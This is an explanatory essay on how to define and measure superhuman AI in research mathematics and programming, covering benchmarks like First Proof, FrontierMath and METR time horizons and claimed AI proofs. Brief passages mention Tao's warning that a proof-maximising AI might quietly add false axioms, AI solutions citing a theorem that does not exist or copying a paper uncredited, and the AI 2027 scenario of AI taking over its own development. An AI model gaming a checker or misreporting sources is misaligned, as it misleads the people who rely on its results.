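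Suppose an AI system and a mathematician each attempt the same ten problems, one after another. The system solves six in one hour each and never solves the other four. The mathematician solves all ten and spends 100 hours on each.

The mathematician finishes the whole set after 1,000 hours, and the system never finishes it. Yet the system is 100 times faster on the problems it solves, and its median time over the whole set is one hour, because the median doesn't depend on how long the worst cases take.

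Now suppose that the system ran 1,000 copies in parallel during that hour. The elapsed time is the same, but each solution took 1,000 hours of total working time instead of one, so by that measure the system is ten times slower than the mathematician. To compare costs, suppose that each copy costs $1 an hour to run and the mathematician is paid $100 an hour.

| Measure | System | Mathematician | Comparison |
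|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time for the six problems | 6 hours | 600 hours | System 100 times faster |
| Clock time for all ten | Never finishes | 1,000 hours | Mathematician wins |
| Working time for the six, with 1,000 copies | 6,000 hours | 600 hours | System 10 times slower |
| Cost of the six, with 1,000 copies | $6,000 | $60,000 | System 10 times cheaper |

All four rows describe the same performance. Clock time seems the right measure if the worry is how soon an AI could produce a discovery, and cost seems right if the question is whether anyone would still hire a mathematician. Working time shows whether the AI is fast because each copy thinks quickly or because many copies work at once, but it is less useful for comparing the AI with people, since an hour of one copy's work is not much like an hour of a person's.

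The four failures also take up time. If the system gives up on each after an hour, it spends ten hours on six solutions, or 1.67 hours per solution, and is 60 times faster than the mathematician. If it gives up on each after 100 hours instead, it spends 406 hours on the same six and is only about one and a half times faster. A system that gives up sooner on problems it can't solve can therefore look far faster than another that is just as good at mathematics.

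Extra copies can raise the success rate too. If "never" really means that one copy has a 0.1% chance of solving a hard problem in an hour, and the copies succeed or fail independently, then 1,000 copies have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Developers often use a similar method, having a model write many solutions and select the strongest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best answer. The natural human opponent for such a system is a team, which is what dreev chose.

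Setting a deadline and asking who is more likely to have succeeded by then avoids most of these puzzles. The Manifold market on proving theorems does this with a typical open conjecture and a one-year deadline. The answer still depends on the deadline, though. In the example, the system leads six to nil after ten hours, but the mathematician draws level after 600 hours and leads ten to six by 1,000 hours.

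A budget works in much the same way. Besiroglu's bet with Litt allows $100,000 of computing per paper, which Litt describes as a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write one for *Annals*. A trader asked whether the $100,000 has to cover failed attempts. If only one run in 100 produced a good enough paper, and each run used the full budget, each good paper would cost $10 million.

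### How often must it succeed, and who accepts the proof?

Hilton's definition requires the system to succeed every time, so the system falls short if it misses a single problem that a human could have solved. Besiroglu and Litt want a repeatable ability, but they agreed that one exceptional achievement, such as a proof of one of the most famous conjectures, would probably be enough. That exception makes sense for a bet about importance but would be odd for a claim about speed, because one great proof could come from luck or from a huge search too expensive to repeat.

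dreev considers an AI that cracks a famous open problem but often gets stuck on things that an amateur can do. His proposed test is whether people would regard a human with the same abilities as the greatest mathematician of all time. This is a reasonable way to imagine the case, but no human has ever had that mix of abilities, so it is hard to know what people would think of one.

The definition would also have to specify who or what accepts a proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee to Lean. Lean can check a formal proof within minutes, but the rules still need to list the axioms that the proof may use. At the OpenAI event, Tao warned that an AI whose goal is to prove as much as possible might quietly add its own axioms. With one false axiom, it could prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof, so added ones are easy to catch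 if somebody checks the list.

People have to check ordinary written proofs, which is slow. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question about the Millennium Prize problems, requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Peer review in mathematics often takes more than a year, so a proof that took an AI one hour could resolve the question two calendar years later. The market on 129 conjectures handles this better because, once a majority of mathematicians accept a proof, it uses the date someone posted it.

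With these choices made, the phrase could describe a test like this. A panel of mathematicians with no stake in any AI company selects 100 open problems from ten fields and approves a Lean statement of each. Five leading specialists in each field work on its problems for a year without AI. The system works on all 100 for a month without human help. It passes if it solves more of them than the specialists do, at a lower total cost, with proofs that Lean accepts using only agreed axioms.

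This specification is precise enough to bet on, but testing it would take fifty leading mathematicians away from their own research for a year. They might solve only three of the problems, and if the system solved five, the difference could easily be luck.

A simpler option is to publish the list of problems and compare the AI with all mathematicians, but then nobody would know how hard people had tried to solve them. Tao said at the OpenAI event that many of the thousand or so problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős had attracted almost no further work. If an AI is the first to solve one of those, that may be because it was faster than the best mathematicians or because nobody else was working on it.

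### How much of mathematics is proving?

Even a perfect criterion for proving theorems would cover only part of what mathematicians do. At the same OpenAI event, Tao divided a mathematical project into six tasks: coming up with a problem, generating strategies, selecting one, carrying it out, verifying the result and communicating it. A theorem-proving threshold tests more or less the middle four, because the problem is supplied and nobody has to understand the answer.

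Some of the most valued work in mathematics produces no proof to check. A good definition can simplify a whole area, and a good conjecture can occupy mathematicians for a century. No software can judge the quality of such work the way Lean checks proofs. Tao points out that an AI might generate a hundred conjectures or strategies, but only an expert could give an informed opinion on which are any good.

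In Litt's question about research, AI tools must also be better than humans at creating definitions and making conjectures to count as ahead in all areas. Manifold's *Will AIs be widely recognized as having developed a new, innovative, foundational* goes further and requires a new mathematical theory. More than ten mathematicians at American and European universities must vouch for the theory, including at least two living Fields medallists. dreev left such work out of his market, which makes his question easier to judge but means it covers less of a mathematician's job.

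People disagree about whether AI will find this part harder. *Calabi-Yau at 50* mentions colleagues who think AI will never be creative enough to found new fields. It takes no position itself, because solving open problems already takes creativity. That seems fair, although an open problem at least has a clear stopping point.

How much the omission matters depends on how mathematicians spend their time, and the evidence on that is mostly impressions. In his Stanford keynote, Tao divided the work on a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and "digesting" it, which means understanding the main ideas, how they connect to earlier work and what questions they raise. He said that until about a year before the talk, all three were hard, and roughly equally so. Mathematicians could concentrate on finding proofs because someone who spent months finding one had usually done much of the other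 work along the way.

Equally difficult parts may not take equal time, but suppose each part took a third of the total. An AI that did the first part instantly would make the whole project only one and a half times as fast. If it also did verification instantly, the project would still be only three times as fast, however quickly the AI could prove things.

Other sources say that proving takes up more of mathematicians' time. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that mathematicians spend most of their time finding the insights that make a proof work and turning them into step-by-step arguments. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, describes trying to solve a problem as the usual bottleneck, and thinks AI is now moving the bottleneck to writing up the proof. A commenter on Hilton's post, however, had the impression from some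 mathematicians that the hard part was deciding what to prove. None of these sources measured how mathematicians spend their time. They may also disagree less than they seem to, since an idea that makes a proof possible could count as either "insight" or "proving".

Tao worries that AI is speeding up the first two parts but not the third, a problem he calls "proof indigestion". In the Stanford keynote, he gave the example of a correct ten-page proof by an AI. One of its key lemmas was a well-known result, Mertens's theorem, which a human author would have cited in a line. The AI proved it from scratch and never mentioned the name, so a reader would think it was a central part of the argument. Tao considers a problem finished when somebody can give a talk about the proof and take questions.

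Tao developed this into a revised goal for the profession in his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He began with solving as many unsolved problems as possible, which is close to Arora's definition, then added that someone must verify the solutions and that the mathematical community must be able to understand them. Plus Magazine, which covered his talk on the subject, reports a last stage in which a result becomes part of what the next generation learns. Tao considers this stage the most valuable and the least open to optimisation by AI. It is also nearly useless as a threshold, because the AI that proved a theorem would be long out of date by the time the theorem reached the textbooks.

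## How do today's AI systems compare with the best mathematicians?

AI systems and leading mathematicians don't seem to have competed on the same new problems under the same rules. Any comparison therefore has to combine tests that each cover part of the question, and the results depend heavily on how much people already knew about the problems. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, solved nearly every problem in a set with known answers, and seven of ten whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Within a fixed budget, it reportedly solved two of 68 previously unsolved problems.

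### Problems with known answers

Epoch AI's main mathematics benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a description of the problems as taking specialists hours to days. Each answer is a whole number or a formula, so a computer can mark it.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the set. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, missing one. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra later solved the last problem that every AI had failed, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

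That is a remarkable rise in fourteen months, but Tier 4 doesn't test whether a system can prove its answers. Only the final answer counts, so a model that guesses it from a pattern in small cases scores as well as one that could justify every step. The people who set the problems also had to know the answers, so no score can show that a system has gone beyond the experts.

Abouzaid and colleagues add that short answers suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems that a computer can mark. They also note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems. That access is a reason to want a test whose problems no AI company has seen, though it doesn't show that Astra had seen the ones it solved.

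### Unpublished research problems

Eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, started First Proof in February 2026 to test AI systems on proofs instead of answers. They used questions from their own research that they had solved but whose solutions they had not put online, so they knew that each question had a solution and that an AI system couldn't look it up. The first ten questions had proofs of about five pages or less, and many were lemmas from longer papers and would not have been worth publishing alone.

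The organisers posted the questions, let anyone try any AI system on them for a week, and then released their own solutions. They didn't grade the answers. According to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check, and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts, and objects that the rules forbade this. Selecting a strategy is one of the six tasks in Tao's list, so these suggestions could account for a good share of the work.

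For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves and published the logs. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, with no further human contact (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Every system had to use publicly available models, which ruled out Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). The results may therefore understate what the companies' best systems could do at the time.

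Mathematicians from many fields supplied the problems. Each problem had to have a proof of at most eight pages that relied on a nonstandard insight, and another expert checked the proof. The contributors also recorded in advance how novel the argument was and how hard they thought the problem was. They then tried their problems on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten problems in the final set. This screening probably made the test harder than a random sample of short research problems, while the page limit excluded most of what makes research slow.

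Thirty experts graded the solutions, two or three to each, without being told which system had written it. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction. A correct solution could not be graded lower than "minor revisions" for bad writing or missing citations. Verdicts of "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" both counted as a pass.

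The best system passed six of the ten problems, and seven problems had at least one passing solution. The organisers held a third round in October, with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages.

| System | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, led from ETH Zurich | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model on its own | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | Not tested |
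| Momus, from Princeton | 1 | Not tested |
| MerLean | Not tested | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Not tested | 3 |
| Humanize | Not tested | 0 |

Every system except OpenAI's is a harness, software that calls a model many times, for example to try different approaches and check the results. ProofCouncil's June score should perhaps be seven, because a fault in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering one problem that the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best score as "six or seven".

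### Were the systems faster than the people?

For the June test, the organisers accepted only problems that somebody had already solved. This guaranteed humans a score of ten out of ten, and so the result in Castelvecchi's headline, that humans outperformed AI. No mathematician took the test, and it is hard to believe that any one person could have solved all ten problems, in ten different fields, within a day.

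The contributors' notes allow a better comparison, at least for the five problems where they recorded how long the work had taken them.

| Problem in the June round | Time it took the contributors | Systems that solved it, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
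| Stochastic differential equations | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 |
| Lattice theory | 4 to 5 months | 2 |

The systems were far quicker on the problems they solved. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy made a serious effort over four or five months to prove the result in lattice theory, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved it for $11. ProofCouncil spent $313 on the problem about stochastic differential equations, and the referees admired its proof, which used a different approach from the human one. But the comparison overstates the systems' advantage, because Greene and McCoy were working on a larger conjecture and had to discover that this stronger result was provable, whereas the systems were given the statement and told to prove it.

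The time a person needs to solve a problem is also a poor guide to whether AI can solve it. Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry took him perhaps three or four full days of work, and no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT deduced its solution from a theorem it cited from one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. The cited theorem was essentially the result Guth had asked for.

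Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature and weren't necessarily harder. A discrete geometry problem contributed by Richard Schwartz supports her explanation. He expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier paper to solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the proof in that paper. Some passages followed his wording line by line, and two of the three solutions never cited him.

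Abouzaid and colleagues also found that the solutions tended to give routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. This makes a test of proof hard to grade, because only an expert would notice what is missing.

By October the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten new problems was solved by at least one system, and that the cost of running OpenAI's model on all ten had fallen from $117 to $36. ProofCouncil cost $1,888. The organisers had introduced negative marks to discourage wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.5 or more counted as correct. Siege withheld five answers and got three of the other five right.

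Humanize was the only entrant based on an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and every answer it gave contained major errors. So whether "AI" has reached some level in mathematics depends a good deal on which system is meant.

Ten problems is also a small sample. With nine successes out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to almost 100%. And only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

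### Famous open problems

A test with known solutions can show at most that AI has matched the people who found them. Several results from 2026 suggest that AI has sometimes gone further than mathematicians had on open problems.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a roughly 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that the maximum number of such pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like this an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. As of July, though, Epoch thought that even the most impressive of these results had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory from scratch would be a significant further step for AI.

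In September OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which introduces a set of 82 open problems in mathematics and physics, mentions reports of an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow can blow up when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

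According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted papers the same day showing that certain fluid equations can break down under such a force. In the bitter dispute that followed, an OpenAI researcher was accused of pressing Buckmaster to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which the researcher denied. Because the results came so close together, the case is weak evidence that AI works faster than leading mathematicians.

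On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. Ninety of the 372 appear on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, although AI systems compiled that list. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, which is usually harder than finding a single counterexample.

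The result that most impressed number theorists concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter lie on the line where a quantity called the real part equals 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, told Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

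Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis itself. He works at Anthropic and found the proof with an internal version of its model, Claude. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relied on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

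Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this rank. AI solved this one three years after the survey, although with a mathematician's guidance. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* reports that the work took about six weeks, on a problem people had been trying to solve for 167 years.

### Who has checked the proofs?

These results have had very different amounts of checking, and the Riemann proof has had the most. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean and has no human-readable version. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement,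 and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the results for all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the hidden extra axioms that worried Tao. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped write the proof, but this is a minor concern because so many separate checkers agreed.

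Nobody yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so the problem is still open by Tao's standard, which requires a proof that somebody can explain. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the Millennium Prizes, wrote its rules before such a case was likely and has not decided whether to award the prize.

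OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also comes with a Lean version, as do 42% of the October results (about 156 of the 372). But when Leech and colleagues wrote, on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, which Lean can't check. The Riemann proof avoided this difficulty because other people had written its formal statement long before.

For the other 216 or so October results, readers depend on OpenAI's word and whatever checking mathematicians have done since. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians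 OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

A missing Lean proof is only weak evidence of a mistake. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains the "de Bruijn factor", the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof, and says it is probably very large in theoretical computer science. A correct proof in that field could therefore take a lot of work to formalise.

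The November proof that every relevant zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2 also proves the October result, that none has a real part above 7/8. That result therefore no longer depends on OpenAI's manuscript, but whether the manuscript's argument was correct still matters for judging OpenAI's model.

Expert referees checked the proofs in First Proof's second and third rounds, but the proofs did not have to be written in Lean. This is roughly the standard for a journal article, and the referees caught subtle errors. In June, ChatGPT's solution to the stochastic problem misquoted a published result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to spot this.

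### Why a count of successes needs a denominator

A list of the famous problems an AI system has solved doesn't show how many it attempted. A system that solved five out of ten would be a formidable mathematician, while one that solved five out of 5,000 might only have found the few that were easier than anyone realised.

OpenAI said in October that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The 372 families are about 9% of that total, and the problems it claims to have fully solved are about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The new figure could understate the success rate, because the company published only results it judged significant, or overstate it if more of the proofs fail. Outsiders can't tell how hard the 4,000 problems were without seeing the list.

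Failed attempts add to the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each published result cost $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, OpenAI paid for about 17 attempts per full solution, or about $1,700 to $17,000. That would still be well below the $100,000 that Besiroglu and Litt allow for a paper worthy of *Annals*.

OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

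Epoch set up FrontierMath: Open Problems partly so that models would be scored against a fixed set of problems. Epoch chooses the problems in advance, with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians, so a company can't leave out the ones its model failed to solve. Epoch also has a set of 68 Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of these (3%) within the fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts. The extra attempts more than doubled its score, so any result has to include the budget.

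Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, tested AI on ordinary conjectures. They collected conjectures from mathematics papers posted since February 2026 and drew 200 at random, one per paper. They gave all 200 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the unresolved ones to a stronger version, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still unresolved, with the earlier attempts to read.

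The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, which would settle more than 60% of the conjectures if all were correct. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed these solutions and accepted 84% of them, leaving 105, or just over half of the sample. Each attempt typically cost under $2.

That success rate would be astonishing if it held up, but no expert has checked the solutions, and many of the counterexamples are less impressive than they sound. About 60% of those that passed review in the first two passes were "off-the-shelf", meaning examples a specialist would try first. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures presumably meant to exclude such cases and forgot to say so.

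The sample also shows why it matters how hard people have tried to solve a problem. A conjecture from a paper a few months old may have been studied only by its author, perhaps for an afternoon. Tao has said that many Erdős problems, though decades old, are almost as neglected. By contrast, generations of the best mathematicians worked on the Riemann Hypothesis and failed. Of all AI results, this one is the hardest to explain by saying that nobody had really tried.

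Even there, it would help to know how much computing the six weeks took and how many other famous problems the same model tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians also rarely list the problems they gave up on, so nobody knows how often a Fields medallist who attempts an open problem solves it.

### Which versions of the threshold are met?

The best public systems are now faster and cheaper than typical mathematicians on short, well-posed research problems. Abouzaid and colleagues thought that a mathematician might create and answer a few questions like those in First Proof in a year. GPT-6 Astra solved seven in at most a day for $36, although it didn't have to create them. There is less evidence comparing the systems with the best specialist in each field, but the recorded times from June suggest that they are faster than those specialists too when they succeed.

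AI has also helped to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Metaculus's question about the Millennium Prize problems requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The proof probably wouldn't count, because Alpöge guided it for six weeks and there is no readable paper.

Besiroglu's bet with Litt looks close to settled in the AI's favour. The October result on the zeta function is number theory, and if Kontorovich is right about its importance, it is well above the usual standard of *Annals*. However, it was one of the few results that took more than one prompt, so the average cost may not apply to it. Litt will also want to see a correct argument, and perhaps a second paper as good.

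No system that outsiders have tested meets Hilton's threshold of doing ten years' human work in a couple of hours, with no failures. ProofCouncil had 24 hours in October and missed a problem that mathematicians had already solved, and Astra missed three. These systems don't meet dreev's version either, since a team of Fields medallists could presumably have solved some of the problems they missed. OpenAI's unreleased model may be much more reliable, but a selection of its successes can't establish that, just as one spectacular proof can't establish that Claude is reliable.

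Nobody has yet made a fair comparison between AI systems and the best specialists. The results so far suggest that AI would solve more problems in total if the list covered many fields and most of the problems were close to published work. It is much less clear which would do better on problems like Guth's.

None of this answers Litt's broader question about every area of research, because it also covers making conjectures and definitions. The Riemann proof may contain the kind of new theory Epoch is looking for, but somebody will have to understand the proof to find out. The First Proof organisers consider that side of mathematics at least as important as proving, but as of June they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure it.

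## How is superhuman programming defined and measured?

In programming, unlike research mathematics, AI has competed against very good programmers on the same new problems. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Each human team has three students who share one computer for five hours, and a judging program runs their code on hidden test cases.

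Beating the best team at the ICPC would be a clear threshold, and AI has already passed it, but few people would conclude that AI can replace a company's engineers. A contest problem has an exact statement and needs one short program, which nobody has to look at again once it passes the tests. Engineers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote, often for customers who aren't sure what they want.

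### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined a threshold for coding inside an AI company. The forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent.

The threshold is called a "superhuman coder". An AI system qualifies if the company that owns it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents (copies of the AI that work through tasks by themselves) as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also do the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured only by how long a task takes, so an agent that thinks no faster than a person could still qualify by making fewer false starts. The agents must also cover every human researcher's area of expertise.

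A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 agents, each doing the work of 30 copies of the best engineer. Together the agents would do as much coding as 90,000 copies, which is 900 times what the company's engineers could do even if all 100 were as good as the best. Each agent would use 1/60,000 of the company's computing power.

A job that takes the best engineer 30 working days would take one agent a single day. The other 2,999 agents could shorten it further only if the job can be split up.

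The phrase "on average" is ambiguous because Lifland and Jurkovic don't say how to take the average. Suppose two jobs would each take the best engineer 100 hours, and an agent needs one hour for the first and 100 hours for the second. The agent is 100 times as fast as the engineer on the first job and equally fast on the second, which averages to about 50 times as fast, but it finishes the two jobs together only about twice as fast. They presumably didn't intend such an agent to qualify.

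The definition covers carrying out experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first superhuman coder would be at least as good at choosing experiments as the median researcher at a leading AI company, but they don't require it.

### The Automated Coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a new forecasting model with an easier main milestone, the Automated Coder. *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. An AI qualifies if, using 5% of the company's computing power, it could advance the project without any human coders as fast as the project would have advanced with its human coders and no AI.

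For the company with 100 engineers, an Automated Coder has to match those 100 people as they are, while a superhuman coder has to match 90,000 copies of the best one. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan at first thought the Automated Coder was the harder milestone, because he understood the superhuman coder as needing 30 times the numbers and 30 times the speed just to equal the human staff. Lifland explained that the human staff it has to match are also copied 30 times and sped up 30 times.

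The Automated Coder is compared with humans who work without AI. Since real engineers use AI, a company with an Automated Coder could still slow down if it stopped using its human engineers. Lifland expects people to remain useful after an Automated Coder exists.

This also makes the milestone hard to observe, because somebody would have to know how fast the engineers would work without AI. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has tried to measure how much AI speeds programmers up. Filan, who worked there at the time of the interview, said METR could no longer really do so because nobody wanted to give up their AI tools. Asking the programmers is not a good substitute, because people consistently overestimated how much AI was helping them in an earlier METR study cited by AI Futures Project.

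### How METR's time horizon works

Nobody can test for either milestone directly, so both forecasts start from an AI system's time horizon, which METR can measure. The time horizon is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI model then attempts each task several times, passing or failing each time.

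METR next fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula in terms of logarithms, and it simplifies to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is the S-shaped logistic curve, running downhill. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is exactly one half. The 80% horizon works out as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

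Take two imaginary models with the same 50% horizon of eight hours but different slopes.

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate if β = 1 | Success rate if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

The first model has an 80% horizon of two hours and the second has one of 30 minutes. The first is the better choice for dependable help with short jobs, while the second is better for long jobs if the user can easily recognise a failure and try again.

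METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the metric's main authors, explains that a model's "time horizon" describes how hard its tasks are, rather than how long it works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for eight hours. A thousand one-hour problems in a row also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR wants long tasks to be more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

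A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR times are also new to each task. An engineer who already knew the code might need much less than eight hours for an "eight-hour" task, so the time horizon overstates how much of that engineer's day the AI could take over.

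### The record to 2026

The horizons have grown very quickly. The first four figures below come from the table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. In March METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered some by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
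| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In the January table, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

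Individual figures such as "11 hours 59 minutes" are much less exact than they look. According to METR, the choice of tasks alone often allows an error of a factor of two in either direction. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that difference comes from a few AI research engineering tasks on which the model did extremely well.

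With this method, a model's 50% horizon can even fall when the model improves. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Without those odd failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper, so it crosses the 50% line sooner. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect of a more reliable model.

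METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of shorter and longer tasks, and none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because timing five people on a month-long task would mean paying for five months of skilled work, and some of them might fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters would then lose the measurement just as the systems approached the milestones they care about.

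### From a horizon to a date

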